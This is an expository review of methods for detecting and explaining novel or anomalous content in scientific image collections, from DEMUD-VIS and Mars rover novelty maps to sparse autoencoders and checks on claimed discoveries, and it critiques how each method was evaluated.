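Lee and Wagstaff called their own reading of the pictures anecdotal, so they ran an online experiment. Participants saw the first 20 images that DEMUD-VIS had selected from 445 photographs of yellow objects, such as lemons, daisies and school buses. They said whether each image showed something new compared with the earlier ones. The possible answers were a new type of object, a new aspect of a known type, only minor new details, nothing new, or not sure.

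The researchers randomly assigned some people to see only the images and others to also see the two explanatory pictures, labelled "known content" and "new content". They expected people with explanations to be unsure less often and to report a new type of object more often. They recruited through social networks, Columbia University and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and received 399 responses, 280 of them complete.

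| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share who finished | 80% | 61% |
| People who finished | 159 | 121 |
| "Not sure" answers | 9 of 3,180 (0.3%) | 30 of 2,420 (1.2%) |

The first prediction failed. People with explanations were about four times as likely to answer "not sure". Those without explanations gave this answer so rarely that there was almost no room for improvement, which is unsurprising because the photographs showed familiar things such as lemons and buses.

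Lee and Wagstaff reported a p-value of 0.00003 for this difference, but that overstates the evidence because their test treated the 5,600 answers as independent, although each person gave 20 of them. A single participant who answered "not sure" every time would account for two-thirds of the 30 "not sure" answers in the group with explanations. They could have avoided this problem by comparing how many people in each group ever gave that answer.

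The difference in dropout makes the groups harder to compare. About 200 people started each version of the task. Roughly 40 quit the version without explanations, and nearly 80 quit the version with them. Random assignment cannot keep groups similar if people leave for different reasons, and those who finished the version with explanations tended to have more formal education than those who finished the other. People who found the explanations confusing had more reason to leave, so those who stayed were probably better at using them. This should have made the explanations look more helpful than they were, so it is unlikely to explain the rise in "not sure" answers. The higher dropout rate is also evidence that the explanations made the task harder or more tedious.

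The second prediction also failed overall, because explanations did not significantly increase the share of answers reporting a new type of object. When Lee and Wagstaff then tested the 20 images separately, explanations made that answer significantly more common for three images and significantly less common for three others. If explanations had no effect, 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce one significant result on average. Six is more than chance would usually produce, even though the tests are not independent, so the explanations or the unequal dropout probably changed some answers.

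Judged by the class labels, the explanations moved people in the wrong direction on all six images. Three of the images, a daisy with a yellow centre, some very green bananas, and corn with a green can, belonged to classes the participants had already seen, but people with explanations more often called them new. The other three were the first examples of their classes, and people with explanations less often gave the correct answer, "new type of object".

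Lee and Wagstaff count the first three as a success because people had noticed something new within a familiar class. That is reasonable for the can, which is a new object even though the corn is not. For the daisy and the bananas, "a new aspect of a known type" was a more accurate answer, and the survey offered it. Every image in this group also came with a picture labelled "new content", even when little was new, and people may have seen novelty because of the label alone. A placebic condition, with residual pictures from other images, would have tested this.

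The three images with fewer correct answers came second, third and fifth in the sequence, while the other three came 14th, 16th and 17th. Lee and Wagstaff suggest that people needed time to learn how to read the pictures and recommend more training. This is plausible, but everyone saw the images in the same order, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of practice from differences between the images.

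The task also left out the main reason for explaining novelty, which is that a scientist with a large archive has not seen most of it and may not recognise what a selected image shows. Participants had seen all the earlier images, 19 at most, and already knew what the objects were. The survey also asked whether something was new, not what was new, which is what the pictures are supposed to show. A closer test would give planetary scientists or ecologists selections from an archive they had not seen, ask them to describe what was unusual, and compare their answers with those of colleagues who had only the images.

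### Novelty maps for Mars

Later work on Mars images mostly replaced pictures of the new content with maps of where it is. Kerner and colleagues (2019), in *Novelty Detection for Multispectral Images with Application to Planetary Exploration*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to restore it. An autoencoder trained on typical ground restores unusual ground poorly, and a map of the errors at each position and wavelength shows where the restored image differs from the original.

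Horton, Kerner and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Novelty Detection Capabilities with MSL Mastcam Operations to Enhance Data Analysis*, tried to make such maps useful to the people who plan Curiosity's next moves. These planners may have only five to ten hours to examine new images before they send the rover its commands. The system gives each pixel the score

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the pixel's brightness at six wavelengths, μ is the average over earlier images, and Σ describes how the six values usually vary together. Other methods were better at recognising some kinds of unusual rock, but Horton and colleagues chose this one because its scores and maps were relatively easy to interpret.

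One of the maps picked out a ring of brighter dust around a rock that was almost invisible in the ordinary colour image. But when the researchers ranked about 900 image sets by their highest-scoring pixel, the top scores usually came from parts of the rover, and moving shadows also scored highly. A map could help staff dismiss such images quickly, since they would recognise the highlighted part.

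Horton and colleagues proposed timing staff as they analysed images with and without the maps, and recording cases where staff disagreed that a highlighted region was new. This would have been an application-grounded evaluation with the comparison that the earlier ChemCam test lacked. They had not yet done this, and they acknowledged that adding the maps to the mission's software would need strong justification.

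Detection has improved since then, but the testing of explanations has not kept up. *VAD4Space* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) compared seven newer detectors on images of the Moon and Mars. The Mars images came from *Comparison of novelty detection methods for multispectral images in rover-based planetary exploration* (Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues, 2020), for which two specialists had marked 237 unusual regions. The best newer detector, PatchCore, reached an AUC of 0.81 even though it used only three of the six wavelengths. The best autoencoder in the 2020 study reached 0.705.

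That result was for training images that contained nothing unusual. With a more realistic mix of common and rare images, PatchCore scored 0.80, but when Genilotti and colleagues made 5% of the training images unusual, its score fell to 0.40, worse than guessing. PatchCore stores small regions from the training images and gives a high anomaly score to anything unlike them. If the stored regions include a few unusual rocks, similar rocks no longer get high anomaly scores. DEMUD is designed to have a similar effect, because it adds each image it selects to its model, but it does so only after a person has had the chance to see the image.

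Genilotti and colleagues describe the detectors' maps as meaningful visual guidance for mission staff. They base this on examples they judged themselves, because the data did not show exactly where the unusual feature was in each image. The maps were less precise on Mars images than on lunar ones, which the researchers attribute to the fact that unusual features in the Mars images often fill the whole image.

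*Novelty detection in rover-based planetary surface images using autoencoders* (2026) reports that two types of autoencoder detected novelty about as well as a third, although their reconstructions were visibly more blurred. As with fc8, a method can find unusual images without producing a clear picture of the expected content, which is another reason to test explanations separately from detection.

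### Anomalies in sky surveys

Astronomers have larger collections and have checked more of the selections, but they have seldom tested explanations. *Machine-Assisted Discovery Through Identification and Explanation of Anomalies in Astronomical Surveys* (Wagstaff, Huff and Rebbapragada, 2021) compared DEMUD with three other detectors on measurements of 11.9 million objects from the Dark Energy Survey. Astronomers had spent 18 months removing faulty entries from the catalogue, so the researchers could check how many of each detector's selections the astronomers had also removed.

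Isolation Forest looks for items that a few random splits can separate from the rest of the data. It agreed with the astronomers most often, and the researchers chose it over DEMUD. Measuring agreement may have put DEMUD at a disadvantage, because a detector can score well by finding thousands of similar faults, while DEMUD avoids selecting the same kind of item twice. The best detector depends on the purpose, so it is useful to have a tool, such as *Domain-Agnostic Outlier Ranking Algorithms*, that lets scientists run and compare several on their own data.

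Isolation Forest selected 14,491 objects, 96% of which astronomers had removed. The researchers examined the other 538 and judged that 71% were measurement errors or corrupted data, 9% were normal, and 20% were potentially interesting, including likely supernovae. Observations with a telescope at the Palomar Observatory confirmed that one source with a strange colour was a compact galaxy forming new stars.

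Separate explanations for all 14,491 anomalies would have been too much to read, so the researchers sorted the anomalies into 50 groups and tested a method that explained each group as a whole. For each group, the method drew a graph of the measurements most closely tied to the group being anomalous. Groups whose graphs showed measurements of data quality tended to be errors, while those whose graphs showed measurements such as brightness in one colour tended to be real objects. The graphs could save reviewers time, but the study did not compare reviewers who had them with reviewers who did not.

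In slides published by Caltech, Wagstaff separates two things an astronomer may want to know about an anomaly: why the algorithm chose it, and how it compares with other items. DEMUD's reconstruction and residual partly answer both, since they show what the model could and could not reproduce from earlier selections. Many other systems provide neither. Gangler, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *Signatures to help interpretability of anomalies*, write that astronomers quite often have to work out why a program has flagged an event. *Interpreting anomaly detection of SDSS spectra* (2025) adapts LIME to explain unusual spectra from another large survey. Images are harder to explain than spectra, which have wavelengths that an astronomer can read, as in the original DEMUD study. The recent systems described in *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (2026) turn each image into a feature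 vector before a standard detector ranks it, so astronomers are left with the same kind of unnamed numbers that Wagstaff and Lee faced.

Even a good explanation of what is new does not show whether it matters. The program Astronomaly uses feedback from the user to judge this. *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that many anomalies are artefacts of no scientific interest, so the user rates a small, well-chosen set of objects and the program reorders the rest to match. Johnston (2023) reports in *Machine learning algorithms can find anomalous needles in cosmic haystacks* that Astronomaly found 1,635 anomalies among nearly four million galaxy images, including 18 previously unidentified sources with very unusual shapes. The user's ratings guide the ranking but do not explain why the program ranked an object highly.

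*Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Cutouts from the Hubble Legacy Archive* (2025) used a program to find unusual images in the Hubble Space Telescope's archive, but people explained them. The program learned from labelled examples and ranked all 99.6 million images by anomaly score. The researchers then looked at the top 5,000, made a first guess at each object from its shape, and searched databases for earlier papers about anything within three arcseconds of its position.

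## Finding and naming patterns in image collections

DEMUD and its successors explain why one image stands out. Scientists may also want to find patterns across a whole collection, such as a trait that separates two kinds of butterfly or a change that spread across a city over ten years. A pattern like this can appear in thousands of images, none of them anomalous. Researchers now look for such patterns in two ways. Some train a sparse autoencoder on feature vectors and then name the features it learns. Others have a language model propose descriptions and use a program to score them against the images.

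### Writing an image as a few active features

A sparse autoencoder turns a feature vector x into a list of activations z, one for each of its features, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. In the basic version,

z = ReLU(A(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction, meaning the set of numbers that the feature contributes to the rebuilt vector x̂. Training adjusts A, D, b and c to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

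||x − x̂||² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activations, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose the feature vector of a butterfly photograph is (2.1, 1.6, 3.0, 0.5), b is zero, and the autoencoder has 20 features. Only three are active:

| Feature | Direction | Activation | Name given by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 2 | red patch |
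| 8 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | dark wing |
| 17 | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | 1 | white fringe |

Multiplying each direction by its activation and adding the results gives (2.0, 1.6, 3.0, 0.6), so the squared error is 0.02. A fourth feature with an activation of 0.14 could remove that error. But if λ is 0.3, it would add 0.042 to the penalty, so the three-feature description has the lower total.

A sparse autoencoder usually has many more features than the vector has numbers, so without the penalty there would be countless ways to write the same vector. A collection may contain thousands of concepts while any one image contains only a few, so researchers hope that a description with few active features will pick out those concepts. The training objective doesn't guarantee this. If red patches and white fringes always occurred together, using one feature for both would incur a smaller penalty than using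 two.

TopK versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest activations. Matryoshka autoencoders are also trained to rebuild the vector from just the first part of the feature list, which tends to make the early features general.

People or language models usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. The crowdsourced tests of unit descriptions showed that names based on these images can be too narrow or too broad.

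### Proposing differences in words

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) introduces VisDiff, which compares two sets of images. One model captions the images, and a language model uses the captions to propose differences between the sets. CLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits an image, then ranks the proposals.

The ranking step guards against proposed differences that don't exist or that appear in only a few captions. Suppose the proposal is "tables on the pavement", and three recent street photographs have CLIP scores of 0.31, 0.28 and 0.22 for this text, while three older ones have 0.25, 0.19 and 0.17. The recent photograph scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A proposal that fitted both sets equally well would have an AUC of about 0.5.

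The paper describes VisDiff as an aid to people who must interpret its output themselves. It may well miss some meaningful differences, and it can inherit errors from the models that write captions, propose differences and rank them. If CLIP cannot recognise a property, a correct proposal about it will rank low.

*Visual Chronicles* (Deng, Peng and Genova, 2025) used multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, to find trends in tens of millions of Google Street View photographs taken over more than ten years. A trend was a change that occurred often across a city in a given period. Nobody specified the kind of change in advance or labelled any examples. No model can take in so many photographs at once, so the system divided the analysis into smaller problems and combined the results. In San Francisco, it found that many storefronts had gained outdoor dining areas and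 that miles of overpass had been painted blue.

These findings are written as sentences, so anyone can compare them with the photographs without having to interpret them first. But a method that works through language can only find properties that a model can detect and put into words, which is easier for café tables than for a difference in wing pattern that specialists have not described. A sparse autoencoder can isolate a property that nobody has named, provided the vision network represents it, but someone then has to work out what the property is.

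### Fish parts and butterfly wings

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders could recover things people already knew about but had not included in the training. They used DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels. It divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch by 1,024 numbers. The autoencoders had 16,384 features and learned from 100 million patches.

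In the first experiment, the researchers trained the autoencoders on general photographs from ImageNet and tested them on ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people had marked the regions belonging to 151 classes, such as "person" and "toilet". For each class, they found the feature whose activation best indicated which patches belonged to that class. They ranked the patches by that feature's activation and calculated the average precision, which is high when patches of the class rank first. A class counted as recovered if its best feature had an average precision of at least 0.3. Purity is the share of a feature's 16 most strongly activating patches that have the same label.

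| Method | Mean average precision | Purity | Classes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means (sorts patches into clusters) | 0.031 | 0.795 | 2.6% |
| PCA (finds the directions of greatest variation) | 0.093 | 0.612 | 7.9% |
| SemiNMF (adds up parts, without requiring sparsity) | 0.088 | 0.696 | 7.9% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 0.748 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder with TopK | 0.389 | 0.788 | 57.6% |

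The best autoencoder recovered about 87 of the 151 classes, compared with 12 for PCA. The autoencoder had an advantage because the researchers could choose the best of 16,384 features for each class, but only the best of 256 PCA directions. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because k-means also had 16,384 clusters and recovered only four classes. K-means still had the highest purity. The top patches in its clusters looked consistent, but the clusters covered too little of each class, so a researcher who viewed only those patches would have overrated them.

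In the second experiment, Beattie and colleagues trained autoencoders on 56,300 photographs of fish and tested them on 4,600 others in which specialists had marked ten body parts. The autoencoders recovered seven of the ten. They did worse on rare parts than on parts that occupied many patches, such as the head. This is a serious weakness in a tool for discovery, because people are more likely to have overlooked something rare.

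In the first two experiments, the researchers used labels to find the matching feature. A scientist looking for something unknown has no such labels and cannot study 16,384 features one by one. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore ranked features by relevance to a question. They used *Heliconius* butterflies, in which subspecies of two species have evolved to look almost identical. Biologists have spent decades finding small differences between these mimics.

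The researchers trained autoencoders on 24,800 butterfly images. For each feature, they took its highest activation anywhere in an image and measured how well that number separated the two subspecies in a pair:

selectivity = 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

A value of 1 means the feature separates the subspecies perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The street photographs in the earlier example, with an AUC of 0.89, would have a selectivity of 0.78. The calculation requires each butterfly's subspecies but no labels for its traits.

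A co-author who specialises in *Heliconius* wings examined the five highest-ranked features for each of three pairs of species. In every pair, the top feature matched a known diagnostic trait: the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of the rays on the hindwing, or the position of the red patch on the forewing. Three to five of the five features matched known traits, depending on the pair. One feature also brought up an image of one species that had been labelled as the other.

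These results show that the ranking can save an expert a lot of searching, but the study didn't find, or claim to find, a new trait. A feature counted as a success only if it matched a trait that biologists had already described, so a new trait would have counted as a failure. In at least one pair, up to two of the five features matched no known trait. They could be new traits, or they could reflect something irrelevant, such as how a museum lit its specimens. The researchers leave the search for new findings to future work with specialists.

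It is also unclear how far the expert's judgement can be relied on, because someone who knows the traits and expects to see them may find one in an ambiguous heat map. The study did not mix in randomly chosen features to test for this.

Similar methods are used elsewhere in biology. Beattie and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Donhauser and co-authors on extracting biological concepts from a network trained on microscope images, and a 2026 report by Wang and co-authors of a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. If confirmed, the biomarkers would be a discovery rather than a rediscovery, though they come from data on chemical changes to DNA, not images.

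### Known and unknown concepts

By the time researchers tried sparse autoencoders on scientific images, disappointing results had made many language model researchers sceptical of them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a position paper that first appeared in 2025, that those results came from tasks that involve acting on concepts a researcher has already specified. Sparse autoencoders may be poor at such tasks, they suggest, but still good at discovering concepts the researcher could not have specified.

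The disappointing results come mainly from two large evaluations. Kantamneni and co-authors compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the language model's own feature vectors. Wu and co-authors tested 500 concepts in their AxBench benchmark and found that four simpler methods detected them better than an autoencoder did. Prompting and fine-tuning also steered models better than an autoencoder did. After such results, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

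Peng and colleagues consider this unsurprising. The activations are computed from the feature vector, so they cannot contain more information about a basketball player than the vector does, and in practice they contain less. Anyone who already knows which concept to look for can train a classifier on the full vector, but that classifier cannot identify other concepts worth looking for.

Their main evidence for discovery is a study by Movva and co-authors of what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an autoencoder on feature vectors of the headlines, selected features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. The descriptions became hypotheses, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as asking a language model directly, and people rated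 them as more helpful. In another study, Lindsey and co-authors found that when a language model wrote a rhyming couplet, a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line ending in that word. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, which they then tested by intervening in the model.

The argument's strongest point is that people can check a discovery without relying on the autoencoder. If a feature leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests attract clicks, they can have people mark which headlines are about protests and compare their clicks with those of other headlines. This comparison would be valid even if the feature had missed half of the protest headlines, whereas a detector meant to flag every such headline would fail if it missed that many.

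However, this check catches only false discoveries. If the autoencoder has no feature for a rare property, researchers will have no hypothesis about it to test. The paper also calls a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have said beforehand that it answered the question, even if the concept is familiar. Finding that surprise attracts clicks would count, but a biologist looking for a new wing trait needs one that other biologists have not described either. Almost all the paper's evidence comes from text, where a language model can usually put a feature into words.

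Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider tasks with known concepts more important than discovery, and that success at discovery would not justify more work on autoencoders if those researchers are right. They also accept that the division between the two kinds of task is not absolute, since some newer studies report good results with known concepts.

### Comparison with random features

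Passing the usual tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found real structure if features that have learned very little can also pass them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) investigated in two ways whether such features can pass.

They first created artificial feature vectors from 3,200 known directions to check which directions an autoencoder recovered. Each vector had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of the directions. In the more realistic version, some directions occurred far more often than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, while TopK recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost only the most common directions, which resembles the difficulty with rare fish parts.

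The second test used real vectors from language models. The researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds. In the first, feature directions stayed fixed at random values. In the second, directions could move only a limited distance from random starting points. In the third, the researchers fixed the part that determines which inputs activate a feature. A language model described each feature from up to 15 texts that activated it strongly, and another copy of the model used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the feature. For one type of autoencoder, the predictions were 90% accurate after ordinary training and 88% accurate when directions had to stay near their random starting points.

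The comparison is less damaging than it first appears, because the version that did well was only partly random. Its directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees, which is a large turn given that unrelated directions in vectors of this length are almost at right angles. The rest of the autoencoder trained normally. Stricter versions did worse on several tests. With its directions completely fixed, one autoencoder accounted for 58% of the variation, compared with 85% after full training. When the researchers instead fixed what activated each feature, only about 30% of the features had descriptions that predicted activations with more than 70% accuracy.

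But even the strict versions did well on one test that matters for discovery, which was to find the single feature that best indicated a given concept, such as the sentiment of a review. In one comparison, the best feature with fixed random directions was right 70% of the time, the same as after full training. An autoencoder with more than 70,000 features will contain some that match a concept by chance. The recovery of scene classes by Beattie and colleagues is therefore hard to interpret, because they also chose the best of thousands of features and did not include an autoencoder with random parts.

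Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. Their results are a serious problem for claims that a feature reveals how a network works, because a nearly random feature would have looked as convincing. They matter less to a researcher who only wants a hypothesis about headlines or butterflies, since a partly random feature can still suggest a correct one, which new data can confirm.

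### Tests with labelled and edited photographs

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for images in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained autoencoders on feature vectors of photographs of birds and everyday scenes. People had already recorded attributes of the birds, such as a striped belly, and the objects in the scenes were labelled. They then measured how closely the photographs that activated a feature matched the photographs with a given attribute. Because an autoencoder may divide one attribute between several features, they also allowed groups of up to three features, counting the attribute as present if any feature in the group was active.

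Such a match could come from a coincidence in the data. If most birds with striped bellies stand in grass, a feature for grass will match the attribute "striped belly". The researchers therefore used an image generator to edit photographs, for example changing a bird's belly from plain to striped while keeping the rest of the image the same. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. After that edit, features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off.

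The score is the average change in the features for the added attribute minus the average change in the features for the removed attribute. Suppose that, in 100 pairs, the features for "striped" switch on 60 times and off 5 times, an average change of 0.55. If the features for "plain" switch off 50 times and on 10 times, their average change is −0.40. The score is 0.55 − (−0.40), or 0.95.

Trained autoencoders did much better than an untrained one on both the matching test and the editing test, and the untrained one scored close to zero on the edits. This partly answers Korznikov and colleagues, because it shows that training gives image features real content that a suitable test can detect. It also supports their criticism of common tests. An earlier paper had checked one common score, which measures how similar a unit's activating images are, against crowd workers' answers. Yet the score's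 average over a whole autoencoder barely distinguished trained features from untrained ones. The score was designed for individual features, so it may still be useful for comparing one feature with another.

Larger autoencoders often matched the recorded attributes better but responded less reliably to the edits. With TopK on the bird photographs, matching improved up to 2,048 features, while the editing score peaked early and then fell sharply. Some of the better matches in large autoencoders were therefore probably coincidences. The researchers recommend moderate sizes. Beattie and colleagues used four times as many features as the largest autoencoder in this study, but they trained on patches instead of whole images, so the recommendation may not apply to their work.

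All the autoencoders scored well below classifiers trained directly on the feature vectors to recognise each attribute. This agrees with what Peng and colleagues say about known concepts. Klotz and colleagues call their evaluation human-grounded because people supplied the annotations, but nobody looked at a feature and tried to say what it meant, so it is functionally grounded in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme.

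### Whether a second run finds the same features

Training starts from random numbers, so two autoencoders trained on the same images with the same settings can learn different features. A scientist who finds an interesting feature in one run needs to know whether another run would have produced it.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently autoencoders learn the same features when trained again, using two vision networks and two language models. They trained each autoencoder three times, paired each feature with its closest counterpart in another run, and calculated the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For the vision network CLIP, about 4,000 of the 12,288 features in a basic autoencoder had a similarity above 0.7 across runs, so about two-thirds had no close counterpart in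 the other runs.

The researchers attribute part of the problem to the autoencoder calculating activations in a single step. This gives a rough answer, and training then adjusts the feature directions to suit it. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, had found a related weakness with images of handwritten digits. A single step works best when the feature directions are nearly at right angles, so it works less well for features that tend to resemble each other. Their alternative picks the best feature, subtracts its contribution, and then finds a feature that fits what is left, much as DEMUD searches for what its model cannot reproduce.

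ConSDL, a method proposed by Choi and colleagues, finds the best activations for each image separately before updating the directions. It then recalculates the sizes of the active features without the sparsity penalty, which would make them too small, and discourages near-duplicate features from being active together. On CLIP, about 9,000 of its 12,288 features had a similarity above 0.7 across runs. Averaged over all four networks, the similarity was 0.84, compared with about 0.71 for the six existing types of autoencoder. The best existing type came within 2% of ConSDL on this measure, but it was much less consistent in how strongly features responded to each image.

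Consistency does not prove that a feature is real, because a method with a systematic bias will repeat its mistakes. The researchers address this concern with artificial data, in which more consistent methods also recovered more of the true directions. ConSDL recovered nearly all of them in 16 settings, though none of these settings had as many directions relative to the length of the vectors as the test by Korznikov and colleagues. Duplicates can also inflate the consistency score. When the researchers ran ConSDL on CLIP without its last two steps, its average similarity was still 0.84, but 9,270 of the 12,288 features were duplicates.

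The extra features appear to be more specific. Where a basic autoencoder had one feature for beer-related objects, ConSDL had separate ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Such finer distinctions could be useful to a biologist, but the researchers interpreted the features themselves from selected examples, and nobody tested whether other people would give them the same names. ConSDL also takes more computation, and the experiments used fairly small networks.

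### When people name groups of errors

All these methods rely on somebody looking at a set of images and saying what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether such descriptions of a network's mistakes are true. Several algorithms group similar photographs that a network got wrong, so that a developer can recognise a weakness, such as failing to detect stop signs in snow. Earlier researchers had mostly judged these groups by whether people could describe them.

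Fifteen computer science students each examined 12 groups of up to 20 photographs that a network had checked for everyday objects. The algorithms Domino and PlaneSpot had chosen some of the groups, and the others were random selections of the network's errors, included as a control. The students did not know how each group had been chosen. For each group, they described the kind of photograph they thought the network did badly on, marked the photographs that fitted their description, and rated how hard the description had been to write.

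The researchers then found other photographs that fitted each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these photographs than on photographs of the object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
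| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Photographs fitting the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Only Domino and random errors differed significantly in how many hypotheses were correct. Both algorithms did significantly better than random errors, and about equally well, in how many photographs fitted the description. The students also found the algorithms' groups easier to describe. Yet about half the hypotheses from PlaneSpot were wrong. Across both algorithms, the number of photographs that fitted a description had almost no relation to whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall.

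A description can fit every photograph in a group and still suggest a false hypothesis, because the grouping algorithms tend to select images that the network got wrong. Suppose a network misses 30% of trains, whether or not there is snow. Among 100 photographs of trains in snow, it will miss 30, and an algorithm that groups similar errors may show a developer 20 of them. The developer sees 20 snowy scenes, all of them failures, and wrongly concludes that snow is the problem.

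People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students examined each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from the two algorithms. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. All three agreed on a group of photographs in which the network had missed broccoli on pizza, but many other groups could be interpreted in several ways.

The study is small, and its margins of error were calculated as if the hypotheses were independent, although each student wrote 12 of them. It tested developers' hypotheses about a network rather than scientists' hypotheses about nature. Still, it measured whether people reached a true conclusion, which the autoencoder studies by Beattie and colleagues, Klotz and colleagues and Choi and colleagues did not. A biologist who names a feature from its top images could be misled in the same way as the students, because those images are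 also an unrepresentative selection.

### Checks on a claimed discovery

A researcher who believes that one of these methods has found something new can test the description on images that nobody used to find the pattern or describe it. This matters most when there are many candidates. If 16,384 features had no real connection with a butterfly's subspecies, about 800 of them would still pass a test at the usual 5% threshold. A second training run should also find the pattern. If it doesn't, the pattern may be an accident of the model's random starting values.

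A simple baseline, such as clustering or an autoencoder with random parts, should fail to find the pattern. If the baseline finds it, the pattern may still be real, but it is not evidence for the more elaborate method. An expert should confirm the pattern, ideally without knowing which candidates the method ranked highly. Finally, somebody has to search the literature and ask other specialists whether the pattern was already known.

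| Check | Butterfly features (Beattie and colleagues) | Error groups (Johnson and colleagues) | Features from repeated runs (Choi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds on other images | Not reported for butterflies; fish parts passed on separate images | Passed by 73% of Domino's hypotheses and 49% of PlaneSpot's | Names not tested |
| Found by a second run | Partly: autoencoders with other settings ranked similar features highly | Not tested; different people often disagreed | Passed by about 9,000 of 12,288 features on CLIP |
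| Not found by a simple baseline | Not tested on butterflies; no random autoencoder in any experiment | Partly: random errors led to correct hypotheses 35% of the time | Compared only with other autoencoders |
| Confirmed by an expert | Yes, by one co-author | Researchers measured the network's errors directly | No |
| Not already known | No, by design | Not examined | Not examined |

The trends in San Francisco are easy to confirm from dated photographs, but it is harder to say whether they were unknown. Residents had seen the outdoor tables, and whoever ordered the blue paint knew about it. The system could add a count of how widespread a change was, which no resident could have made.

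The highly ranked butterfly features that matched no known trait are the best candidates for a discovery in these studies. Biologists could describe what each feature seems to respond to, measure that on specimens from another museum, and check whether it still separates the subspecies. If the difference disappeared under different lighting, the feature would reflect how the specimens were photographed rather than a trait of the butterflies.
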